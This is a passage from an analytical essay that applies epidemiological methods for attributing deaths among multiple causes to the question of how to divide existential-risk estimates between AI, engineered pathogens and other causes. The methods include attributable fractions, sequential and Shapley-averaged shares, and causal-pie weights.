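An estimate posted on an online forum in 2023 goes part of the way towards such a table. It is conditional on somebody developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070. AGI here means AI that can do all economically valuable mental work as well as a human professional. Assuming this happens, the estimate gives a 5.7 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control, in which people cannot adequately limit, redirect or stop what an AI system does. It gives a 6.0 percent chance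 of other AI-related existential catastrophes, in which people remain in control of the AI system but misuse it or suffer from its wider effects. This second group includes engineered pandemics and nuclear war made more likely by AI.

The estimate starts from forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus, which implied a 17 percent chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 that kills at least a tenth of humanity. Dividing this by a 65 percent chance of AGI by 2070 gives 26 percent. The estimate then uses a tree of 16 scenarios, which differ in how intense the competition is, how fast AI improves, whether one system or several become dominant, and whether the systems are aligned. Each scenario has a guess for how much of the risk comes from loss of control and how likely humanity is to recover. Unrecoverable loss of control came to 22 percent of all AI-related catastrophes, and other unrecoverable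 ones came to 23 percent. Multiplying each by 26 percent gives the two final figures.

The inputs are rough, as the paper acknowledges, and the near tie between 5.7 and 6.0 comes from its judgements about the tree, since the 26 percent applies equally to both. But the layout is useful because it lets readers get a figure that fits their own definition of "AI risk", which Aird could not do with Ord's 1 in 10. Someone who counts only loss of control can use 5.7, and someone who also counts misuse can add 6.0 to get 11.7.

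The forum's categories are only a partial precedent because they divide up AI risk and have no row for pathogens. If AI escapes human control in all 35 of the imagined catastrophes without a pathogen, these categories would put 45 under loss of control and 30 under other AI-related causes. The 40 joint catastrophes would be divided between the two, and a biosecurity official could not pick them out of either. The categories also assign mixed cases to a single cause. For example, if a misaligned AI system damaged people's ability to tell what was true, and this led to a nuclear war, the war would count entirely as loss of control.

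### Too many rows

Two causes need only three rows, but n causes can have up to 2ⁿ − 1 combinations in which at least one is present. That maximum is 7 for three causes, 15 for four, and 2,047 for the 11 causes in Ord's table.

Statisticians face a much larger version of this problem. Bishop and colleagues sorted causes of death into 198 conditions, which in theory allow more than 4 × 10^59 combinations. This causes little trouble because they store one record per death and look up combinations as needed, rather than listing every possible one. The 183,131 deaths can fill at most 183,131 combinations.

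Forecasters have no records to store, so they would have to estimate each combination. Nobody could give 2,047 sensible probabilities, and most would be too small to matter. A budget could keep Ord's 11 rows for catastrophes with one listed cause, add rows for combinations that people take seriously, such as AI with engineered pandemics and AI with nuclear war, and put all other combinations in a final row. With those two additions, the budget has 14 rows that still sum to the total. The forecaster has to choose which combinations get a row, but a poor choice only moves some of the risk to the final row, where readers can see how large it is.

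A forecaster could also write down a limited number of scenarios, give each a probability, and tag it with every cause it involves. This is closer to what statisticians do with death certificates. A reader could then add up the probabilities of all the scenarios with a given tag or pair of tags, so the forecaster would not have to guess which pairs people will ask about.

### What a mention is worth

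A more serious objection is that a mention does not show how much a cause mattered. Minhas and colleagues point out that American death records do not include how severe each condition was. Mild diabetes that the doctor noted for completeness looks the same as diabetes that had destroyed the patient's kidneys. Xiao and colleagues warn that the 246,426 deaths in their study are not evidence that diabetes contributed at all. On the certificate form, doctors are supposed to list conditions that contributed to the death, but researchers cannot check whether each doctor listed only those.

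Doctors also leave out conditions they might have included. In one American study of people known to have diabetes, 540 died, and only 39 percent of their death certificates listed diabetes. Recording practices also change. AIHW's *How many deaths and how many causes?* describes a 2017 ABS project to code more of what coroners write, including social circumstances such as a relationship breakdown. AIHW expects this to raise the number of causes per death in some cases, even if people are dying in the same way.

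Forecasters could especially easily list AI as a contributing cause too often. Scientists already use it for routine work, so future attackers would probably use it for something, if only to summarise papers or translate instructions. If forecasters tagged every such case, nearly all engineered pandemics would move to the row for both, and the figure for AI would rise just because AI had become common. England's early count of COVID-19 deaths had the same fault, since it included deaths to which the infection had not contributed.

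This problem does not arise in the imagined futures because all 40 joint catastrophes needed both causes, so it makes little sense to ask which cause mattered more in that row. Some researchers weight the conditions on a death certificate so that the weights for each death sum to one, but all 40 catastrophes would still have needed AI even if it were given a weight of one half.

Real forecasts will rarely be so clear. Suppose a group had an 80 percent chance of making its pathogen without AI, and AI raised this to 90 percent. A forecaster who puts the resulting catastrophe in the row for both AI and pathogens treats it like one that would have been impossible without AI. A forecaster who leaves it under pathogens ignores AI's contribution. To do better, the forecaster has to estimate how many of these catastrophes would still have happened without the AI system.

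## Measuring what would vanish without each cause

Suppose AI raises a group's chance of making a pathogen from 80 to 90 percent, and every success ends in catastrophe. If the group makes the attempt in 100 different futures, 90 end in catastrophe with AI, and 80 of those would have done so without it. A record of contributing causes would list AI in all 90 catastrophes, but only 10 of them, or about 11 percent, would not have happened without AI.

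Epidemiologists call this proportion the *attributable fraction*. It is the proportion of cases that would not have occurred if one cause had been absent or reduced to a stated level. Mansournia and Altman (2018), in *Population attributable fraction*, give the formula as

attributable fraction = (O − E) ÷ O

where O is the observed number of cases and E is the number expected without the cause. The imagined situation in which E cases occur is the *comparison world*. Nobody can observe it, so researchers always have to estimate E.

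Mansournia and Altman's example comes from Richard Doll, who helped to establish that smoking causes lung cancer. Starting from 11,189 lung cancer deaths in England and Wales, Doll calculated that 1,875 would have occurred if nobody had smoked. The difference is 9,314 deaths, or 83 percent of the total. A doctor cannot use this figure to identify which smokers would have escaped the disease, because some of the smokers who died would have been among the 1,875.

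### Deaths from Hurricane Maria

An estimate of this kind can include deaths that no certificate links to the cause. Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017 and left parts of the island without electricity for months. The government counted deaths that doctors and officials had attributed to the storm, and by December its count had reached 64. But if a patient died because an oxygen machine had no power, the doctor might have written only lung disease on the certificate.

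The government then commissioned researchers at George Washington University to estimate the excess mortality, the number of deaths above what they would have expected without the storm. They estimated 2,975 excess deaths from September 2017 to February 2018, which put total deaths 22 percent above the expected number. The government adopted 2,975 as the official toll in August 2018. By the formula, the storm's attributable fraction was 22 ÷ 122, or about 18 percent of all deaths on the island in those months.

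The second count is more than 40 times the first and surely closer to the truth, but it depends heavily on E. About 8 percent of the population left after the storm, and a smaller population should have fewer deaths. Ignoring these departures would have raised E and lowered the excess to 1,191. A Harvard-led team asked 3,299 households about deaths instead of using official records. It estimated 4,645 excess deaths by the end of 2017, but the survey was small for this purpose, and the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 793 to 8,498.

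Neither team could list the people who died because of the storm. The figure of 2,975 is the difference between two totals, whereas the 64 were individual people whose deaths someone had linked to the storm.

### Levin's formula

Often researchers know how common a cause is and how much it raises the risk, but have no direct estimate of E. Morton Levin introduced a formula for this situation in 1953:

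attributable fraction = p(RR − 1) ÷ (1 + p(RR − 1))

Here p is the proportion of the population exposed to the cause, and RR is the relative risk, the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among unexposed people.

Levin's formula follows from the first one. If unexposed people have a risk of r, then exposed people have a risk of r × RR, and the population's average risk is r × (1 + p(RR − 1)). Without the cause, everybody's risk would be r. Subtracting r from the average and dividing the difference by the average cancels r and gives Levin's formula.

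In a hypothetical town of 10,000 people, 4,000 breathe in a harmful dust at work. The dust triples their risk of a lung disease, from 1 percent to 3 percent. There are 120 cases among the exposed and 60 among the other 6,000 people, or 180 in all. Without the dust there would be 100 cases, 80 fewer, so the attributable fraction is 80 ÷ 180, or 44 percent. Levin's formula gives the same answer with p = 0.4 and RR = 3, since 0.8 ÷ 1.8 is 44 percent.

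Because p matters as well as RR, a weak but common cause can account for more cases than a strong but rare one. A cause that multiplies the risk by 50 for one person in 1,000 accounts for about 5 percent of cases, while one that multiplies it by 1.2 for nine people in ten accounts for about 15 percent.

Levin's formula gives the wrong result if exposed people would have had a different risk from everyone else even without the exposure. Suppose that in another town, people who work with dust are also more likely to smoke, and that the dust doubles the risk for smokers and non-smokers alike.

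| Group | People | Risk | Cases | Cases without dust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers exposed to dust | 4,000 | 8% | 320 | 160 |
| Other smokers | 1,000 | 4% | 40 | 40 |
| Non-smokers exposed to dust | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 10 |
| Other non-smokers | 4,000 | 1% | 40 | 40 |
| **Total** | **10,000** | | **420** | **250** |

Removing the dust would prevent 170 of the 420 cases, or 40 percent. Simply comparing exposed and unexposed people gives a relative risk of 4.25, which includes some of the harm from smoking, and Levin's formula then gives 62 percent. Adjusting for smoking gives the correct relative risk of 2, but with that figure the formula gives 33 percent. This is too low because the formula applies the doubling to an average risk, while most of the exposed workers smoke and so have a high risk even without the dust. Doubling a high risk produces more cases.

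A version that Olli Miettinen published in the 1970s avoids the problem:

attributable fraction = q × (RR − 1) ÷ RR

In this formula q is the proportion of *cases* that were exposed. In the second town q is 340 ÷ 420, or 81 percent. Half of the exposed cases would not have occurred without the dust, so the formula gives the correct answer of 40 percent. Researchers can use an adjusted relative risk here because q already reflects the exposed workers' higher starting risk.

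But q is often unknown. According to Vivarium Research's *Population Attributable Fractions*, a set of technical notes for simulation models, the Global Burden of Disease study uses Levin's version. A simulation study cited in the notes found that the resulting error is usually 10 to 20 percent of the true figure. The estimate is too low when the exposure tends to occur alongside other causes of the disease, as in the second town.

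Miettinen's version is also more natural for forecasters, who can first estimate the proportion of catastrophes in which AI plays a part, and then the proportion of those that would not have happened without it. Counting every contributing cause gives only the first number. In the group's 100 attempts, AI plays a part in every catastrophe, so q is 1, and RR is 90 ÷ 80, or 1.125. The result is 11 percent, as before.

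### What the calculation takes for granted

Calling harm "attributable" to an exposure means that the exposure caused it, so the formulas are only as reliable as the evidence for that causal link. Mansournia and Altman also point out that removing one exposure may change others. People who give up smoking may also drink less, and some of the improvement in their heart health would then come from drinking less. Removing a cause also leaves more people alive to die of something else. Without smoking, some people who would have died of lung cancer would live longer and could die of heart disease instead.

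Another assumption is that the cause disappears completely, although some people would go on smoking whatever a government did. For such cases, Mansournia and Altman recommend the generalised impact fraction, which compares the present level of exposure with a lower one instead of zero. If the first town cut the number of workers exposed to dust from 4,000 to 2,000, cases would fall from 180 to 140. The impact fraction would be 22 percent, half the figure for removing the dust altogether.

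An exposure can also be a combination of two things. Mansournia and Altman describe a study of American insurance claims which estimated that 15 percent of opioid overdoses would not have occurred if nobody had taken opioids and benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, at the same time, even if patients could still have taken either drug alone. Forecasters could similarly estimate how much risk would vanish if AI and pathogens both existed but no person or AI system could use AI to make a pathogen. This restriction would prevent the 40 joint catastrophes in the imagined futures and leave the other 60.

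### Fractions that sum past 100 percent

Removing AI or pathogens altogether from the 1,000 imagined futures gives the following results.

| What is missing | Catastrophes left | Catastrophes prevented | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 25 | 75 | 75% |
| Pathogens | 35 | 65 | 65% |
| Both | 0 | 100 | 100% |

The first two fractions sum to 140 percent because removing either cause would have prevented the 40 joint catastrophes, which therefore count towards both. The last row shows the *joint attributable fraction*, the proportion of cases that would not have occurred if several causes had been removed together. This fraction counts each catastrophe once.

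The figures of 75 and 65 match the numbers of catastrophes involving AI and pathogens only because the example assumes that every joint catastrophe needed both. If some of the groups that used AI could have caused their catastrophes without it, AI's attributable fraction would be lower than 75 percent, while the number of catastrophes involving AI would still be 75.

*Why population-attributable fractions can sum to more than one* (Rowe, Powell and Flanders, 2004) explains that people with several risk factors may have more than one way of avoiding a disease, so adding up the fractions can count the same prevented case more than once. Our World in Data's *Why isn’t it possible to sum up the death toll* (2023) gives an example with five imaginary deaths. Removing hepatitis C would have prevented three of them, and removing smoking would also have prevented three, but removing both would have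 prevented four. The separate fractions are 60 percent each, and the joint fraction is 80 percent.

Hammond, Selikoff and Seidman's large 1979 study of American asbestos workers shows the same thing in real deaths. Among men who neither smoked nor worked with asbestos, about 11 in 100,000 died of lung cancer each year. The rate was 58 for asbestos alone, 123 for smoking alone and 602 for both. For men with both exposures, removing smoking would have lowered the rate to 58, a fall of 90 percent, and removing asbestos would have lowered it to 123, a fall of 80 percent. These fractions sum to 170 percent, although removing both exposures could have prevented only 98 percent of the deaths.

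Phenylketonuria, which Rothman has used to teach the component-cause model, is the extreme case. Removing either the genes or the phenylalanine would prevent every case, so 100 percent of cases are attributable to genes and 100 percent to diet. Calling the disease half genetic and half dietary to make the shares total 100 percent would understate the effect of changing the diet, which prevents far more than half of the damage.

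### Krieger's case against neat totals

Krieger (2017), in *Health Equity and the Fallacy of Treating Causes of Population Health*, argues that the causes of health cannot be made to sum to 100 percent. One of the estimates she criticizes is a famous 1981 table in which Doll and Peto estimated the share of American cancer deaths due to each cause. They attributed 35 percent to diet, 30 percent to tobacco, 10 percent to infection and smaller shares to other causes. Their best estimates sum to 97 percent, so the table looks almost like a complete division of the total.

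Doll and Peto wrote in the same article that a "neat balance sheet" adding up to 100 percent was inappropriate when causes interact. But they ignored the overlap because they thought that most separate methods of prevention would affect only a small share of cancers, and they hoped that nobody would add up the figures, which people then did. When Peto published a nearly identical table in 1985, he gave the total as "200 or more" and explained that the known figures came to about 100 by coincidence.

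Their reason for ignoring the overlap resembles Ord's argument about double catastrophes. Two unrelated causes that each account for 3 percent of cases would share only about 0.1 percent of cases. Diet and tobacco, at 35 and 30 percent, would share more than 10 percent even if they were unrelated. The overlap could be much larger if neither cause could produce the outcome without the other, as with AI and a pathogen in a joint catastrophe.

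Krieger goes further and says that the sum *must* exceed 100 percent when several factors contribute. That seems right for a complete list of causes, since almost every case needs more than one thing to go wrong, but the fractions for a short list can add up to any total. If the imagined futures included no joint catastrophes, the fractions for AI and pathogens would sum to exactly 100 percent, even though every catastrophe also needed other conditions that the budget does not list. A total of 100 percent is therefore not evidence that a forecaster made a mistake, or that the listed causes never work together.

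She also criticises researchers who confuse the causes of a disease with the causes of differences between people. Her best example is a 1933 parable by the biologist Lancelot Hogben. In a besieged city, a million children are stunted for lack of vitamins, while a biochemist with a private supply feeds four children properly. Diet explains almost none of the variation in the children's weight, because nearly all of them have the same bad diet, but better food would make the whole population much heavier.

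This could become a problem for research on AI misuse. If every group that tries to make a pathogen uses AI, researchers can't learn what AI contributed by comparing successful groups with unsuccessful ones. They would need to compare these groups with others that don't use AI, or find other evidence of what the groups could have done without it.

### How the Global Burden of Disease study combines risks

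The Global Burden of Disease study estimates attributable fractions on a very large scale. For each risk factor it sets a minimum-risk exposure level, the level that would do the least harm across the population. This level is zero for smoking, but for blood pressure the study uses a low, healthy range because zero blood pressure is fatal.

They then estimate how exposed people are, how much each level of exposure raises the risk of a disease, and what fraction of that disease would vanish if everyone were at the minimum-risk level. Multiplying this fraction by the health lost to the disease gives the loss attributable to the risk factor. *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* covers 676 pairs of a risk factor and a disease or injury. For high blood pressure, for example, the researchers estimate the losses from heart disease and stroke separately,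 then add them up.

To find the joint effect of several risk factors on one disease, they start with a product:

joint fraction = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₙ)

Each f is the attributable fraction for one factor. If removing the first factor prevents 50 percent of cases, half remain. If removing the second prevents 20 percent, it eliminates a fifth of that half, leaving 40 percent of the original cases. The joint fraction is 60 percent, while the separate fractions add up to 70 percent.

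The formula works if removing the second factor prevents the same proportion of cases whether or not the first has been removed, which is roughly what happens when exposures are independent and their relative risks multiply. The data on asbestos workers come very close to meeting this condition. Putting their 90 and 80 percent into the formula gives 98 percent, the same as the fraction calculated directly from the death rates.

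The formula does worse on the imagined futures. With 75 percent for AI and 65 percent for pathogens, it gives a joint fraction of 91 percent, but the true figure is 100 percent. The formula implies that about nine catastrophes needed neither cause, but the example contains none. Forecasters who have estimated a separate row for joint catastrophes should add the three rows instead of using the product.

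Independence also fails when one risk factor acts through another, as salt does through blood pressure. Lowering everyone's blood pressure to the safest level would already remove most of the harm from salt. The study corrects for this by reducing the fraction for salt to the part that does not act through blood pressure before calculating the product.

Suppose high blood pressure accounts for 50 percent of deaths from some disease and salt for 10 percent, and four-fifths of salt's effect passes through blood pressure. The uncorrected joint fraction is 55 percent. The correction counts only the 2 percent from salt that doesn't pass through blood pressure, which lowers the joint fraction to 51 percent. The researchers still report 10 percent for salt by itself, because that share of deaths would vanish if only salt intake changed.

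### The results for 2023

In 2023 the world lost 2.80 billion years of healthy life to death and illness. *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries* attributes 1.27 billion of these years, about 45 percent, to the joint effect of its 88 risk factors. High blood pressure ranks first among the individual factors, at 8.4 percent of all the years lost, followed by fine-particle air pollution, high blood sugar and smoking.

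Adding the single fractions gives a much less useful number. *Supplementary appendix 3* (2025) lists the 25 leading risk factors for people aged 50 to 69. High blood pressure accounts for 13.3 percent of their lost health, smoking for 11.2 percent, high blood sugar for 9.6 percent, and so on down to less than 1 percent for a diet low in seafood fats. The 25 figures add up to 93 percent. A reader who mistook this sum for a joint fraction would think that removing all 25 factors would eliminate nearly all lost health in this age group.

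The true joint fraction for this age group must be considerably lower, because many of the factors damage the same hearts and blood vessels. Putting all 25 percentages into the product formula gives about 62 percent. This is only a rough check, since the researchers calculate each disease separately and then correct for factors that act through one another. The worldwide figure of 45 percent is not directly comparable either, because it covers all ages. Among people aged 15 to 49, the 25 leading factors sum to only about 49 percent.

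Attributable fractions can be negative. For children aged 5 to 14, the appendix attributes −0.3 percent of lost health to low temperatures, meaning they would lose slightly more health without the cold. AI's fraction could also be negative, in principle, if AI prevented more catastrophes than it caused, for example by helping scientists make vaccines quickly. Counting the catastrophes in which AI played a part would not reveal this, because the count would leave out those it prevented.

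The 45 percent estimate also covers a particular set of factors in a particular year. The other 55 percent includes harm from causes the study does not cover, and some of that harm may be just as preventable.

### Great-power war and other existential risk factors

Ord's estimate that great-power war accounts for a tenth of all existential risk is an attributable fraction, although he did not calculate it from data. O is his total risk of 1 in 6, or about 16.7 percent, and E is the 15 percent that would remain if such a war were impossible. The difference is 1 in 60.

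He thought the difference would be this large because, without the threat of war, countries would cooperate more on other dangers and build fewer weapons. War therefore acts largely through risks that already have rows in his table, much as salt acts through blood pressure. Adding a row for war would count the same risk twice, and so would adding his figure for war to the full fractions for AI and pandemics.

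In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Ord said that the method allows a fair comparison between risks and risk factors. He thought people who worry about existential risk were too quick to admire someone who works on asteroids and to overlook someone who tries to reduce tension between China and America. But he also called the idea dangerous. Almost everything good for society, such as better education, might reduce existential risk a little, and people could use this as an excuse to keep doing what they already liked. A cause can have a large attributable fraction even if one more person could do little about it.

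His remarks on climate change show how loose such estimates can be. Besides his range of 0.1 to 1 percentage point, he suggested that climate change might raise the largest risks, such as AI and engineered pandemics, by about a tenth. These two total 13.3 percent in his table, so removing that increase would lower them by about 1.2 percentage points, slightly above his range. The mismatch hardly matters for guesses this rough, but it would be a mistake to treat them like the study's estimates for smoking.

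Nobody expects to reach his comparison world, either. No policy could rule out great-power war for a century, so a government would learn more from an impact fraction for a smaller change, such as halving the chance of war. If the risk fell in proportion, that change would reduce it by 1 in 120.

### The tournament's but-for test

Forecasters have also used a what-if question to decide which catastrophes to attribute to a cause. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with strong forecasting records, spent four months debating threats to humanity.

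One question was about the chance that nuclear weapons would cause the deaths of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The organisers included indirect deaths, such as those from a nuclear winter. They used a "but-for" test, which lawyers also use, to decide whether the weapons were a cause. The deaths had to be impossible or extremely unlikely *but for* the substantial involvement of nuclear weapons in the year before. If the weapons could have failed unexpectedly without making the deaths much less likely, they did not count as a cause.

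A test like this gives a yes or no for each event, whereas an attributable fraction measures a change across many events. For example, the group whose chance of success rises from 80 to 90 percent with AI would still be likely to cause a catastrophe without it, so the test would attribute none of the 90 catastrophes to AI. The attributable fraction would attribute 10 of them to AI. The two methods agree in the imagined futures because AI and the pathogen were both strictly necessary to all 40 joint catastrophes.

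The test that the tournament applied to AI and pathogens is less clear. In a summary of the AI results, Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute give the extinction question in short form, as whether AI "will cause human extinction" or reduce the population below 5,000. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, similarly describes questions about a pathogen causing a given number of deaths. Neither summary includes a but-for test, and the wording for nuclear weapons is not enough reason to assume one. If the organisers did apply one to both, an AI-made pandemic would usually count as a yes to both questions.

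The forecasters' arguments suggest that their risk estimates are likely to overlap somewhat. Hadshar reports that teams named bioweapons and nuclear weapons among the ways AI might kill a large part of humanity. A forecaster with this in mind could have counted the same pandemic in estimates for both AI and engineered pathogens.

Forecasting questions can also leave out a joint catastrophe. The specialists in biological risk gave a median estimate of 1 percent for human extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100, a hundred times the superforecasters' estimate. Yet the two groups gave fairly similar answers about laboratory leaks and about attacks by states and non-state actors. Williams suggests that the specialists may have been thinking of something those narrower questions left out, such as an AI system that releases a pathogen on purpose. Forecasters may differ on whether that counts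 as an attack by a "non-state actor".

The totals are not enough to determine how much the forecasters double counted. For catastrophes that kill more than 10 percent of humanity by 2100, the superforecasters' median estimates were 4 percent for nuclear weapons, 2.13 percent for AI, 1 percent for natural pathogens, 0.8 percent for engineered pathogens and 0.05 percent for other natural causes. These sum to 7.98 percent, while their separate estimate for all causes was 9.05 percent. A sum above that total would have suggested overlap, but the lower sum does not rule it out, because the total also covers causes that had no question of their own, and medians of different questions need not add up.

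## Splitting the total into shares that sum to 100 percent

Attributable fractions can overlap, and some epidemiologists regard that as a fault. Chen and Lee (2018), in *Attributing diseases to multiple pathways*, write that a sum above 100 percent "makes no sense" and that the fractions need correcting. Rückinger, von Kries and Toschke (2009), in *An illustration of and programs estimating attributable fractions in large scale surveys*, calculated fractions for heart disease from a survey of 2,217 Americans aged 40 and over, 279 of whom had the disease. With Levin's formula, the fractions for seven risk factors, including smoking, diabetes and high blood pressure, added up to 260 percent. Adjusting each factor for the others lowered the sum only to 194 percent.

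Attributable fractions for different causes don't have to be added up, because each concerns a different imagined change. But a forecaster who says that some part of the total risk "comes from AI" is dividing one whole into shares that cannot overlap. To do this, epidemiologists can start from the joint attributable fraction, which counts each case once, and divide it among the causes. Each cause's *apportioned share* is the part of the total assigned to it by a rule that makes all the parts sum to 100 percent.

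### Removing causes one at a time

The simplest rule is to remove the causes in sequence and credit each with the further fall in cases. Geir Egil Eide and Olaf Gefeller proposed this in 1995 and called the results sequential attributable fractions. Ferguson, Alvarez-Iglesias and colleagues (2016), in *Estimating average attributable fractions with confidence intervals for cohort and case-control studies*, give the formula for two causes, A and B:

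sequential fraction of B after A = joint fraction of A and B − attributable fraction of A

In the imagined futures, removing AI first prevents 75 of the 100 catastrophes, and then removing pathogens prevents the other 25. In the opposite order, removing pathogens prevents 65 and removing AI prevents the other 35.

| Order of removal | AI's share | Pathogens' share | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, then pathogens | 75 | 25 | 100 |
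| Pathogens, then AI | 35 | 65 | 100 |

Both rows sum to 100, but AI's share in one is more than twice its share in the other, because the 40 joint catastrophes always go to whichever cause the forecaster removes first. The same thing happens with real data. Rückinger and colleagues found that smoking's share of heart disease was 21 percent when they removed it near the start of the sequence and 4 percent when they removed it near the end.

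Forecasters sometimes have a good reason to choose one order. Mason and Tu (2008), in *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects*, recommend following the order in which the causes act. In one of their examples, smoking in pregnancy can lead to low birthweight, which raises the risk of mild intellectual disability. AI helps to make the pathogen in all 40 joint catastrophes, so a forecaster following this order would remove AI first and give it 75.

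Ferguson and colleagues are more interested in what people could actually remove. They write that if only one order of removal were possible, its sequential fractions would be the correct division. For AI and pathogens, this could give the opposite result. If governments secured every laboratory and DNA supplier before they controlled AI, the controls on AI would prevent only 35 catastrophes.

### Averaging over every order

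Eide and Gefeller's solution was to calculate the sequential fractions for every possible order and take the average. With two causes there are only two orders:

AI's share = (75 + 35) ÷ 2 = 55

pathogens' share = (25 + 65) ÷ 2 = 45

Of the 100 catastrophes, 35 need AI but no pathogen, 25 need a pathogen but no AI, and 40 need both. Splitting those 40 equally gives AI 55 percent of the total and pathogens 45 percent.

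For any number of causes, the average attributable fraction of a cause k is

share of k = sum over every S of [r! × (K − 1 − r)! ÷ K!] × [F(S and k) − F(S)]

Here K is the number of causes on the list, S is any set of causes other than k, including the empty set, and r is the number of causes in S. F(S) is the fraction of cases that removing every cause in S would prevent, so the second bracket is the additional fraction that removing k would prevent after the causes in S have been removed. The first bracket is the proportion of all removal orders in which exactly the causes in S come before k.

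This is the same calculation as the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s to divide profits among cooperating players. Each player receives the average of what they add to the group across every order in which the members could have joined. Di Maso (2017), in *Estimates of cancer population attributable fractions for multiple risk factors*, treats risk factors as the players, a set of risk factors as a coalition, and the risk that the set causes as the coalition's profit.

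Di Maso lists four conditions that the average satisfies:

- The shares add up to the joint attributable fraction.
- The order in which someone lists the causes makes no difference.
- If a cause adds more in one population than in another, whatever else researchers have already removed, its share is larger there.
- If one cause adds more than another within the same population, again whatever else has gone, its share is larger.

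Sequential fractions fail the second and fourth conditions. According to Ferguson and colleagues, the average is the only method of dividing risk that meets several desirable criteria like these, and they credit this result to a 1997 paper by Land and Gefeller. This is the best argument for the average, because anyone who accepts the conditions must also accept 55 and 45 and cannot adjust the figures to suit a preferred conclusion.

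But the conditions are optional. Another rule from game theory, proportional division, would in its simplest form divide the 100 catastrophes in the ratio of the separate fractions, 75 to 65, which gives AI about 54 and pathogens about 46. Ferguson and colleagues also suggest the option of giving more weight to orders of removal that are thought more realistic. If the order that removes AI first had three-quarters of the weight, AI's share would be 65.

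The exact calculation becomes slow when there are many causes. Ferguson and colleagues estimated that it would take a desktop computer just over three years for 25 gene variants. Averaging over 1,000 randomly chosen orders of removal took two minutes and was accurate enough. For a risk budget, estimating the risk left after removing each of the 2,047 combinations of Ord's causes would be harder than the arithmetic.

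### Smoking, alcohol and oral cancer

Di Maso compared the methods on one set of Italian data, covering 942 people with cancer of the mouth and 2,490 people without it.

| Method | Smoking | Alcohol | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude fraction | 66% | 61% | 127% |
| Fraction adjusted for the other cause | 65% | 48% | 113% |
| Sequential, smoking removed first | 65% | 16% | 81% |
| Sequential, alcohol removed first | 33% | 48% | 81% |
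| Average | 49% | 32% | 81% |

The crude fractions ignore that smokers are also more likely to drink. Adjusting for this changes alcohol's fraction substantially, but the sum is still above 100 percent. The other three rows add up to the joint fraction of 81 percent. Di Maso, Bravi and colleagues published the same averages in 2019 in *Attributable fraction for multiple risk factors*.

The remaining 19 percent of oral cancers would have occurred without either smoking or alcohol, so a full division needs a third row for everything else. That row is empty in the imagined futures because every catastrophe in them involves AI or a pathogen, but a real risk budget would need it.

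The bottom row gives alcohol's share as 32 percent. Readers who saw only that row could not work out that, by these estimates, ending drinking would prevent 48 percent of cases if people went on smoking, but only a further 16 percent if smoking had already disappeared.

### Causal-pie weights

Wen-Chung Lee, one of the two authors who objected to sums above 100 percent, prefers to divide the cases by combination of causes. His method starts from Rothman's component-cause pies. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* (Lee and Wu, 2023) sorts the pies for two causes into four classes: those with only the first cause, only the second, both, or neither. The *causal-pie weight* of a class is the fraction of cases that its pies produce.

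One of Lee and Wu's examples is death from oral cancer among men in Taiwan, where many people chew betel quid, a stimulant made with areca nut. Compared with men who neither smoked nor chewed, the death rate was about 2.1 times as high among those who only smoked, 3.8 times as high among those who only chewed, and 9.5 times as high among those who did both. If the two effects were additive, the last figure would be 4.9. Lee and Wu attribute the excess to causal pies that contain both habits.

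| Class of pie | Weight |
|---|---|
| Smoking, no betel quid | 19.7% |
| Betel quid, no smoking | 18.5% |
| Both | 27.1% |
| Neither | 34.7% |

The weights sum to 100 percent and still show the overlap. Lee and Wu point out that persuading everybody to give up betel quid would prevent 45.6 percent of the deaths, the sum of the two classes that include betel quid. In the imagined futures, the weights are 35 for AI alone, 25 for pathogens alone and 40 for both, so the result is again the budget with a row for joint catastrophes.

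It also becomes unwieldy in the same way. Lee and Wu reworked the Global Burden of Disease study's figures for oesophageal cancer, in which the attributable fractions for five risk factors summed to 115.8 percent. Their table has 32 weights, including one for a combination that accounts for only 0.03 percent of deaths. The calculation also assumes that the five exposures are independent and that their relative risks multiply. Lee and Wu admit that these and their other assumptions are hard to check.

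A reader who wants one number for each cause still has to divide the mixed classes. Lee and Wu say that how to divide a class's weight among its causes "needs further study". An equal split is the obvious choice, and it gives the same answer as averaging over every order. For oesophageal cancer, it would give smoking about 27 percent, compared with an attributable fraction of 39 percent.

Chen and Lee had earlier used an equal split for lawsuits in which a court must decide how far an exposure was responsible for an illness. If the exposure combined with a second factor that arose independently to cause the illness, they hold the exposure responsible for half, because nobody knows which of the two paths the disease took. This reasoning is odd, because in their model such a case requires both factors, so the exposure was certainly involved. If the exposure produced the second factor, they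 attribute the whole case to the exposure. By this second rule, AI would be responsible for all 40 joint catastrophes, because it helped to make all the pathogens, and its total would be 75.

### Weighting the causes on a death certificate

Shares can also come from individual death certificates. Piffaretti, Moreno-Betancur and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying cause-related mortality by weighting multiple causes of death*, tested three ways of dividing each death among the conditions on its certificate. One gives every condition an equal weight. Another gives half to the underlying cause and divides the rest among all the other conditions. The third, which they prefer, also gives half to the underlying cause but divides the rest only among the contributing causes in Part II of the certificate, so the consequences of the underlying cause get no weight.

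They illustrate the schemes with a patient whose chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) led to respiratory failure and then pneumonia.

| Condition | Single-cause rule | Equal weights | Half to underlying cause, rest to all others | Half to underlying cause, rest to Part II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia (Part I) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Respiratory failure (Part I) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.125 | 0 |
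| COPD (Part I, underlying cause) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Diabetes (Part II) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Dementia (Part II) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

Each column sums to one, so the number of deaths in a country stays the same, but how they are divided among causes can change considerably. In the French figures for 2010, the preferred scheme lowered the death rate from cancer by 7 percent compared with the single-cause rule, whereas equal weights lowered it by 36 percent. The preferred scheme raised the rate for mental disorders by 34 percent and for skin diseases by 42 percent.

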